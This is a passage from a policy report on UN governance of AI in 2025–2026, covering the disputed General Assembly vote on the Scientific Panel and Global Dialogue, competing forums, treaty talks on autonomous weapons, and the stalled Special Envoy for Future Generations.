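
Apart from the United States, which had already opposed the Panel's membership, most of the known opponents showed no sign of turning against the Panel or the Dialogue. They seem to have been mainly concerned about who would control what happened to the two bodies next. Governments negotiated the 2025 resolution for seven months under two neutral ambassadors, and nobody asked for a vote on the result. If one state can bring a new text on the same bodies to a committee every autumn, a majority could gradually add instructions that the 2025 compromise left out. Mexico's remark about mandates suggests that some states that voted yes had a similar worry.

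The timing made this more sensitive. The separate process that Ireland mentioned was presumably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, when states may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Diplomats like to start from wording that the Assembly has already adopted, so a resolution passed in December 2026 could give its sponsors an advantage in those talks. Russia's role as the main sponsor probably mattered too. Few European governments want to give Russia a diplomatic success after its invasion of Ukraine, and it had tried to reopen the Pact on the day of its adoption.

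Chumakov's complaint about pretexts has some merit, because few of the reported objections concern what the draft says. But a text that mostly repeats existing commitments was also not worth a divided vote. The Panel and the Dialogue already had their mandates. They lacked money, as Zambia pointed out, and another expression of support would not pay for travel to New York. The vote also left a misleading record. In February, 117 states had voted to appoint the Panel's members, and comparing that figure with 79 could suggest that the Panel lost a third of its supporters in nine months, although the two votes were about different questions.

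### Competing venues

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai that opened on 17 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue closed. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation.

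Experts at the Brookings discussion were unimpressed, noting that no Western country and few African ones had joined. They saw more concern for appearances than clear commitments, and thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. The organisation does not necessarily contradict China's support for the UN, where China can't choose the members or set the agenda. But if the organisation begins to write standards, governments will have to decide which forum to take more seriously.

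The American alternative is Pax Silica, a partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Costa Rica, which had helped lead the negotiations on the 2025 resolution, joined Pax Silica that month. So did El Salvador, less than two weeks before its ambassador opened the Geneva Dialogue. Evidently neither country saw a need to choose between the UN and the United States. Some of the Brookings participants feared that the Chinese and American initiatives together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

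The AI for Good Global Commission belongs to the UN system, but the General Assembly did not create it. The head of the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched it on 2 July with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Its members, about 44 in all, include leaders from Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, the heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At their first meeting, on 8 July, members made it their priority to help the 2.2 billion people still offline.

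The Commission brings together people who can pay for networks and computing power, which the Dialogue may struggle to do. It also gives executives regular access to heads of state without the disclosure rules that governments imposed on the Panel's scientists in the 2025 resolution. The lack of such rules would matter more if the Commission began to advise on regulation than it does while the subject is internet access.

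Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would reach most of the leading developers, but most of the countries that spoke in Geneva would have no seat of their own in the talks.

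### The calendar for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN's digital office will take over coordinating the secretariat from the ITU and UNESCO. The Panel's first full annual report is due in time for the meeting.

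Williams and Cha have a harder job than López and Tammsaar had, because they must seek the "common understandings" among governments that the 2025 resolution calls for. A summary in their own words will not be enough. The November vote suggests this could be difficult, since governments divided over a text even though they had already accepted most of its contents.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit, part of a separate series, in Geneva from 21 June. The review of the Compact follows in September 2027 and may settle whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Panel members' terms run into 2029. The Dialogue is less secure, because participants in the Brookings discussion understood its current mandate to cover only the New York session.

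## Autonomous weapons and military AI at the UN, 2013 to 2026

Governments excluded military AI from the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so neither body may examine how armies use the technology. Diplomats discuss military AI in Geneva, where 128 states belong to a convention on particularly harmful weapons, and in New York, in the General Assembly's First Committee and occasionally the Security Council. In November 2026, after more than twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons, the parties to the convention agreed to keep working for two more years but not to negotiate a treaty.

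The UN handles military AI separately from civilian AI partly out of habit, since disarmament has long had its own committee, conventions and specialists there. The separation also suits several governments. Military powers prefer a forum where they can block decisions, and developing countries that want computing power for clinics and farms have little reason to let a dispute about weapons delay it.

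Some uses of AI fall between the two sets of talks. The Geneva talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Many armies use AI one step earlier, to sort intelligence and suggest targets to an officer. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran in 2026. Because a human approves each strike, such a system isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, even though an officer who must approve hundreds of suggestions a day may check very few of them properly. The civilian bodies can't examine it either. No UN scientific panel collects evidence on how often military systems misidentify civilians as soldiers, and armies rarely publish such evidence.

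### Talks under the weapons convention

In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robots" until they had agreed on rules. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to discuss the subject. According to the Arms Control Association, the convention is meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Separate protocols contain its rules for particular weapons, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people.

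The first informal meeting took place in May 2014. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican supported a ban, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*. After two more informal meetings, the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Its members speak for their governments, unlike those of the Scientific Panel. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

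The parties decide everything by consensus. Unlike the General Assembly, they don't vote when consensus fails, so any one party can block a decision by objecting. The rule appeals to military powers, which might not attend without it.

Many delegations came to favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover systems that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects their operators can't predict or control. For other systems, states would limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and require human supervision. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably be legal because it has a narrow task and the crew can switch it off, but a swarm of drones that spends days hunting people across a city probably would not. The main dispute is over which tier should cover weapons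 that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants to ban all autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, while some governments would allow them under restrictions.

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draft the elements of an instrument before their Review Conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether it would be binding. States agreed in Action 27 of the Pact for the Future, in almost the same words, to develop an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Pact therefore encouraged the existing talks but did not bring a treaty any closer.

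The group finished its work on 5 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, called the agreement "an important step", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

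### The Review Conference of November 2026

In his *New Agenda for Peace* of July 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty of prohibitions and regulations by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of campaign groups, recorded. That October, he and the ICRC's president publicly appealed for new rules by the same date. When the Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, states had not begun negotiating a treaty. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates to move towards negotiations on a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

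Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account is consistent with the shorter news reports. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A majority then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on.

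Supporters made a series of concessions on Friday and through the following night. They proposed a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument of unspecified legal force if it included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the parties had dropped both terms and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

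The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat who attended said a protocol "remains a possibility". In the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow".

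Losing the word "negotiate" probably matters least, because delegates told to elaborate an instrument can still write a complete treaty. But there is no longer any agreement that the instrument must ban anything or bind anyone, and delegates will work under the same consensus rule with the same governments. Unless Russia and the United States change their positions, a voluntary code looks like the most they will produce by 2028. The Associated Press describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations. States missed both that deadline and the harder one he set in 2023.

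### The General Assembly's resolutions

The Assembly cannot settle these questions for the convention's parties, but no single state can block its resolutions. In 2023 Austria and 42 co-sponsors introduced its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly stressed that the subject was urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York, which for the first time included states outside the convention. In 2025 it asked the parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

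In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of resolutions on AI in the military domain. They asked for views on uses other than autonomous weapons, which brought systems that recommend targets into a UN discussion. Mexico added a resolution in 2025 on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Some of the votes in this table come from SGI's *Adoption of UN Resolution Marks a Historic Milestone Toward New International Law* (2024) and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The other rows come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and an earlier United Nations summary. The 2024 figure for military AI is the First Committee's vote, and the other figures are the full Assembly's.

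| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
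| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |

Russia has opposed every one of these texts. The United States supported them under President Biden and opposed them under President Trump. Its delegation said the military AI resolution risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Michael Kratsios had made the same argument to the Security Council six weeks earlier. Yet the resolution only set up three days of talks and urged states to study the subject.

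Other countries moved in the opposite direction. India voted against the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024, perhaps because they expected to need such weapons against Russia. Of these six, only Poland abstained in 2025. China has abstained on autonomous weapons every year, which lets it avoid making a commitment without being blamed for blocking one.

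The three days of talks on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to Klare. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected any binding measure, and most participants agreed only that more consultations would be useful. In the autumn, 163 states supported that year's resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote came weeks before the Review Conference and evidently had little influence on the states that opposed a treaty there.

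The nuclear resolution divided states more than the others. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Yet the American, British and French governments had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The three Western governments presumably objected less to the principle than to letting the Assembly make demands about their most secret systems.

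### Debates in the Security Council

The Security Council sometimes uses its binding powers to set general rules. In 2004, for example, it required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It held high-level debates on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025, but none led to a mandate.

The presidency of the Security Council rotates every month, and the country that holds it can choose a subject for debate. Britain called the first debate on AI, which its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired. Guterres asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and supported a new UN body for AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that governments should not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone. China wanted the UN to coordinate international rules. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing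 AI at all and said the matter belonged in specialised forums.

The United States called the December 2024 debate, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired. Guterres warned against combining AI with nuclear weapons and repeated his request for limits on autonomous weapons. South Korea called the third debate, where Guterres said, "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm." At that debate, Kratsios and China's representative set out their opposing views of the UN's role.

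A Council president can hold a debate without members agreeing on an outcome, but a resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Russia doubted the Council's role in 2023 and the United States rejected global governance of AI in 2025, so both would probably have vetoed binding limits. The five permanent members are also among the countries with the most to lose from restrictions on military technology. A narrower resolution, perhaps one requiring states to keep AI-guided weapons from terrorist groups, would have a better chance because it would not restrict the permanent members' own armies.

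### The case for a treaty and the case against

Almost every government accepts that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether its rules are enough. Under that law, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage.

A commander who sends drones to destroy tanks in an empty forest within the next hour knows roughly what they will find, so she can judge the danger to civilians. If she instead releases them for three days over a region where farmers drive tractors and families are fleeing, she can't know what they will attack or who will be nearby. Opponents of a treaty say that the second attack is already illegal. Supporters reply that existing law doesn't specify how long or how far a weapon may search on its own, so each army will set its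 own limits, usually in secret. The supporters seem right, because general principles are hard to apply when the person responsible doesn't know the time, place or target of an attack.

Governments that prefer national rules can cite American policy. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it reviews the legality of new weapons. A ministry can revise such rules as the technology changes, whereas amending a treaty could take a decade. But the ministry can also weaken the rules at any time, and its enemies have no reason to trust a review they cannot see. Many countries have no regular procedure for such reviews.

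Some opponents also argue that autonomy could save civilians, because a machine doesn't panic or take revenge and might abort an attack when it detects a child. This may be true of some systems, and the two-tier approach could permit those, but it isn't a good argument against banning weapons that nobody can control.

Their military argument is harder to answer. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that finds its own target has a large advantage in a war like the one in Ukraine. The difference between a piloted and an autonomous drone may be a few lines of software, which inspectors could not see from outside and an army could install overnight. A government that expects an invasion would worry about obeying a ban that its enemy ignored. Supporters of a ban often cite the one on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before armies had used the lasers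 widely and have mostly respected, but blinding lasers were never as useful as autonomous drones are likely to be.

Supporters answer that waiting makes the problem worse. In the 2025 draft, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the First Committee warned of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". That spread would endanger every army, including those of the states now resisting a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) lists China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and each will have more to give up in ten years than now.

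Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. A majority of the Assembly could convene negotiations without the consent of Russia or the United States, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 74 states had joined that treaty, none of them nuclear-armed. The 1997 landmine treaty was more effective because many countries that had used mines joined it and destroyed their stocks. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would restrain few of the armies likely to use such weapons soon. It could still stop companies in its member states from supplying parts for the banned systems, and it would give a future American or Russian government a finished treaty to join.

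## Future generations and global risk after the summit, 2024 to 2026

On 7 October 2024, Guy Ryder, the UN Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced at a sustainability conference in Hamburg that Guterres would appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. Governments had merely taken note of the idea two weeks earlier. Ryder expected the appointment "in the coming weeks", according to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026). The post was still vacant in early December 2026, when Guterres had less than a month left in office.

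Ryder's news surprised even supporters of the post. Adam Day, a researcher at the UN's own university, wrote in United Nations University's *Coming soon* that he and many others had assumed the issue was dead after months of difficult negotiations. He expected the envoy to press for the representation of future people everywhere from the Security Council to technology company boards, and to publicly name those that failed to provide it. He also wanted governments to respond to long-term risks including AI, autonomous weapons and synthetic biology.

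### From the announcement to the hold

In late 2024, Guterres requested $8.5 million to start carrying out the summit's decisions in 2025, but he did not yet ask for money for the envoy. All of the $8.5 million was for the Pact and the Global Digital Compact, and none was for the Declaration on Future Generations, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The expert Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions supported only seven of the 23 proposed posts, a United Nations press summary reports. The Assembly approved $2.9 million, according to IISD.

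In March 2025 Guterres told governments that he would appoint the envoy later that year (UN Geneva, 2025). His first budget proposal for 2026, the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), followed on 28 May and included $1,062,800 for the envoy's office. The UN would move three posts from donor funding to the regular budget, create two more, and pay for travel and outside services.

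In June a budget committee rejected the proposal for an envoy's post, Day wrote in United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. He did not name the committee, but it was probably the Advisory Committee. Guterres's revised budget of September, the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), mentions that the Advisory Committee had reviewed a request for a donor-funded post at the rank of Under-Secretary-General. By then Guterres had dropped the envoy's post from the budget. He promised that existing UN staff would help governments carry out the Declaration in 2026, and that the Secretariat would reconsider what the work required before making another proposal.

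The UN had meanwhile finished the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposals, which were due by 31 July 2025. The official tracker, the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, marks that milestone as completed but describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold, pending further decisions by Member States", citing the UN's finances and reforms. Tilbury found the same wording there in August 2026.

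### The cash shortage and UN80

The UN's money troubles began well before 2025. At the start of 2024, members owed $859 million to the regular budget, which was $405 million short of cash. If the UN had spent the full budget, it would have been unable to pay its bills by August, according to the United Nations proposal of May 2025. Managers restricted spending and borrowed from the UN's reserves and the accounts of closed tribunals, but the UN still almost ran out of money in December, when $490 million of that year's payments arrived. In 2025, managers planned to hold back about $400 million, and by early March they had raised this to about $600 million, or 17 per cent.

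Guterres launched UN80, named after the organisation's 80th anniversary, on 11 March 2025. It aims to make administration cheaper, review the tasks that governments have given the UN, and change the UN's structure. The search for savings produced the first large cuts in September, when he lowered his 2026 budget request from $3.7 billion to $3.2 billion, 15.1 per cent below the 2025 budget, and proposed removing 2,681 posts, or 18.8 per cent. Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) quotes his warning to governments that October about the consequences of not paying in full and on time.

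The Advisory Committee accepted nearly all of these cuts, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025). The Assembly adopted a $3.45 billion budget at the end of December, IISD reported. The cuts reached offices with much stronger mandates than the envoy's. Guterres's plan removed 105 posts from the office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, and governments largely followed the committee's advice to cut further, according to IDPC's *UN80 reform* (2026).

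UN80, the reform that was supposed to decide the envoy's future, was in dispute. Day wrote that everyone liked the idea of saving money but "few seem to like UN80 itself". Governments complained that the process was opaque or neglected their priorities, and staff feared that quick cuts would weaken important work.

### Whether money was the reason

The official explanation is partly convincing. An Under-Secretary-General holds one of the highest ranks in the UN, and it would have been awkward to hire one while abolishing more than 2,000 posts. But the office would have cost less than 0.03% of the May budget. The committee had also considered a donor-funded post, so a shortage of governments' money can't fully explain the refusal.

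The wording agreed at the summit also made the envoy's office easier for a committee looking for savings to refuse, because governments had not asked for it. In the May budget, the Secretariat listed $341,000 for the UN's digital office under "new and expanded mandates" and cited the Pact as its authority. It listed the envoy's office under "other changes" and cited no resolution, presumably because governments had only taken note of the proposal for an envoy, which creates no mandate.

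Stronger wording would not have guaranteed funding. States decided in the Pact to intensify their use of diplomacy and mediation, but the Advisory Committee opposed most of the posts Guterres requested for that work. It supported some and invited him to justify the rest in the next budget.

Some governments also disliked the Pact as a whole. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2025) records that in June 2025, in a committee that reviews the UN's programme plans, Russia and Iran expressed reservations about the Pact and Argentina dissociated itself from every mention of it. Their recorded remarks did not concern the envoy, whose office was in a part of the budget that the committee had not been reviewing. But the three governments would probably have opposed any attempt to strengthen the wording by consensus.

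The most likely explanation is that the shortage put every new post at risk and the weak wording left this one without protection. If so, securing the post will require members both to start paying on time and to request the post in a resolution.

### An envoy paid for by donors

In September 2025, on the first anniversary of the Declaration, campaigners tried to get around the shortage. In SOIF's open letter, *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, they asked for an appointment that year with "philanthropic support". SOIF later counted more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals among the signatories. They included Derek Walker, the Welsh commissioner, and Thomas Hale of the Oxford group that had helped design the Declaration.

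The signatories accepted that the UN should not add staff in a crisis without a compelling reason. They thought the envoy was justified because somebody should make officials consider the long term while they reshaped the whole organisation. The envoy would help governments apply the Declaration, connect it to negotiations on other global issues, and get UN bodies to act on it.

Day similarly argued that cutting the UN's capacity to respond to disasters saves money this year, but that the long-term cost of disasters is already trillions of dollars. An envoy could promote assessments of how each cut would affect later generations, and could help governments decide which of the UN's thousands of tasks to keep. A related article from United Nations University suggests asking whether each task prepares the UN for the global risks of the next several decades.

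That is a good test for a budget cut, but it doesn't obviously require an envoy. Governments could ask existing staff for the same assessments, and Day conceded that an envoy could not directly influence the budget process. The stronger reason to appoint one is that nobody else at the UN has the job of complaining when officials skip the assessment.

A privately funded envoy might spend her time on her donor's favourite cause, and future people couldn't object. A donor worried about AI and a donor worried about falling birth rates would probably want different envoys, and each could sincerely claim to be helping future generations. Several donors, public disclosure and a fixed term would reduce the problem. SOIF has written that philanthropic money for the post exists, but it named no donor or amount.

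WFM-Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* observes that governments that don't want strong oversight of their policies resist giving an envoy much authority. Supporters, however, worry that an envoy would lack the power to change anything. An envoy weak enough for every government to accept may not be worth a donor's money.

Donors' offers may also address the wrong problem. If the request that failed in June 2025 was for a donor-funded post, more donations will not get it through the same committee. Guterres could perhaps have appointed somebody part-time on a nominal salary, as Secretaries-General have done with other envoys. That person could have started work, though with little staff or standing.

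### What the UN has set up instead

Guterres created a task team on future generations in 2025, as part of a larger structure for carrying out the Pact, according to IISD. His office also became responsible for building a network of focal points, one official in each UN body who would encourage colleagues to consider the long term. The network's first meeting was due in the first three months of 2026. In August Tilbury still called it "incoming" and reported no results from it.

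Jamaica and the Netherlands, which had led the negotiations on the Declaration, announced a Group of Friends of Future Generations during the summit. In such groups, governments coordinate their positions informally, so most of their work leaves no public record. Tilbury describes this one as pushing for the Declaration's implementation but mentions no resolution, funding or joint proposal. The Group may have had some indirect influence, since Jamaica also co-chaired the working group behind the March 2026 resolution on mandates, under which the UN's work should take future generations into account. There is no evidence that the Group secured that wording, and the wording does not require anyone to appoint an envoy.

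The UN Futures Lab is the most established of these bodies. Guterres set it up about two years before the summit, so it did not result from the Declaration. It has published a practical guide to planning for different possible futures. Day thought the Lab could give the envoy a ready-made office.

Tilbury argues that this less visible work may matter as much as an envoy, because institutions change when particular people become responsible for routine tasks. She has a point, since a focal point inside the UN Development Programme could see a draft policy months before an envoy in New York heard of it. But a focal point usually has another job and a boss with other priorities, and will find it hard to criticise a project the boss supports, which an outsider could do more easily.

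On 14 July 2026 the President of the General Assembly held an informal meeting to take stock of the whole Pact. According to Tilbury, the meeting reaffirmed the plan to review the Declaration in 2028. It left the envoy's appointment on hold.

### Global risks

Guterres had less trouble with his proposal for a report on global risks, because his staff could write one without a new mandate. States had not agreed to the report he wanted every five years, but the UN published its first Global Risk Report in July 2025. For the report, the UN surveyed more than 1,000 people in over 130 countries. They rated nearly 30 risks, including those from AI, by importance and by how well prepared the world was for them.

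Asking about both importance and preparation was sensible, because a serious danger that institutions already manage fairly well, such as an accident at a nuclear power station, may need less new work than a smaller one that everybody neglects. False and misleading information ranked as the greatest weakness, combining high importance with poor preparation. A year earlier, respondents to the AI Advisory Body's survey had also put damage to the reliability of information first among AI's harms.

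Surveys of this kind measure concern, and people tend to worry most about what they have already seen. Almost every official has dealt with online falsehoods, but nobody has lived through an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a highly capable AI system. The results can help the UN learn which subjects governments are ready to discuss, but they are poor evidence about which disaster is most likely or would kill the most people.

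The Emergency Platform still does not exist, and the review that governments requested in the Pact gave the Secretary-General no new powers. In the next large crisis, the Secretary-General would have to improvise, as Guterres did in 2022, and that would delay the response when speed matters most. The Trusteeship Council has no new role either, because states have not revived the idea that Guterres gave up in 2023.

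### The European Union's strategy

The European Commission, the EU's executive, moved faster than the UN. On 4 March 2026, it adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner responsible, also handles youth, culture and sport.

The strategy has three parts, as Tilbury describes it. Under "Fair Policymaking", the Commission promises to use forecasts and impact assessments more. It will also add its Youth Check, which screens major proposals for their effects on young people, to its standard procedure for preparing laws. "Fair Opportunities" covers education, jobs, housing and health, and includes inheritance tax as one influence on how advantage passes between generations. "Fair Places" covers regions in decline. The Commission also plans an index to track inequality between generations.

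Tilbury finds the contrast with the UN striking, since the EU now has a strategy, a named commissioner and a date for reporting progress. She advises the Commission on education and signed the open letter for the envoy, so she has some stake in both cases, but she is right that the EU has moved faster. The comparison is still a little unfair to the UN, because the Commission, which has its own staff and proposes the EU's laws, could adopt a strategy without the consent of 193 governments.

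The strategy's benefit to people not yet born is less clear. Affordable housing, stable jobs and the Youth Check mainly benefit young people who are alive now, many of whom can vote or soon will. The Declaration's definition of future generations excludes people already alive. If the Commission had to judge a plan for storing nuclear waste, the Youth Check might show little effect on anyone under 30, although the waste would remain dangerous for thousands of years. Impact assessments could fill the gap if officials extended them that far ahead, but an assessment that stops at 2050 would miss most of the people affected.

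### National uses of the Declaration

SOIF claims that the Declaration has "catalysed action in more than 100 countries". Its examples include a caucus on the future in Kenya's Senate, citizen-led debates in Norway about the country's wealth, a movement for a wellbeing economy in Portugal, and the Netherlands' Generation Test, which examines how policies affect different generations.

These are real attempts to take the long term seriously, but SOIF's brief descriptions do not show that the Declaration caused any of them. Governments and citizens had been setting up such offices and projects for decades before 2024, as the Finnish and Welsh cases show. SOIF describes the Declaration as recognising a "wave of experimentation already under way". A campaigner in Nairobi may find it easier to persuade a senator by pointing to a text that Kenya has adopted, but that benefit would be hard to measure.

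The first of the five recommendations in SOIF's handbook on the Declaration is to make sure that the commitments reach domestic ministries and institutions. Diplomats in New York negotiated the text, and a year later many of the officials at home who would have to carry it out had evidently not heard of it.

### The 2028 review

Heads of government and ministers will review the Declaration at a General Assembly meeting at the start of the session that opens in September 2028. They are to use a report from the Secretary-General, by then Guterres's successor, to examine how governments and the UN have carried out the Declaration. The European Commission has timed its own progress report for early 2028 to inform the meeting.

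The Declaration sets hardly any targets, so whoever writes the UN's report will have to choose what to measure. Day suggested some measures in 2024, when he expected an envoy to start soon. The UN could count the governments that have created foresight units or started tracking the long-term effects of their investments, and its own agencies could report how they had represented future people in their decisions. These figures are easy to collect and would let states compare themselves with one another.

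They would also be easy to satisfy on paper. A government can open a foresight unit with three staff and never read their work. The Secretary-General could learn more by asking each government for one decision it changed because of the likely effects on people born later, such as moving a housing project off land that the sea will probably flood by 2080. Many governments would struggle to name one, and the Secretary-General could report that too.

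States could also use the 2028 meeting to reconsider the envoy. Tilbury hopes that somebody will fill the post before then, so that governments do not gather to review "an unfulfilled promise". Guterres made that promise, not the states. They could take note of the proposal again, or they could ask for an envoy in a resolution and agree how to pay for one.
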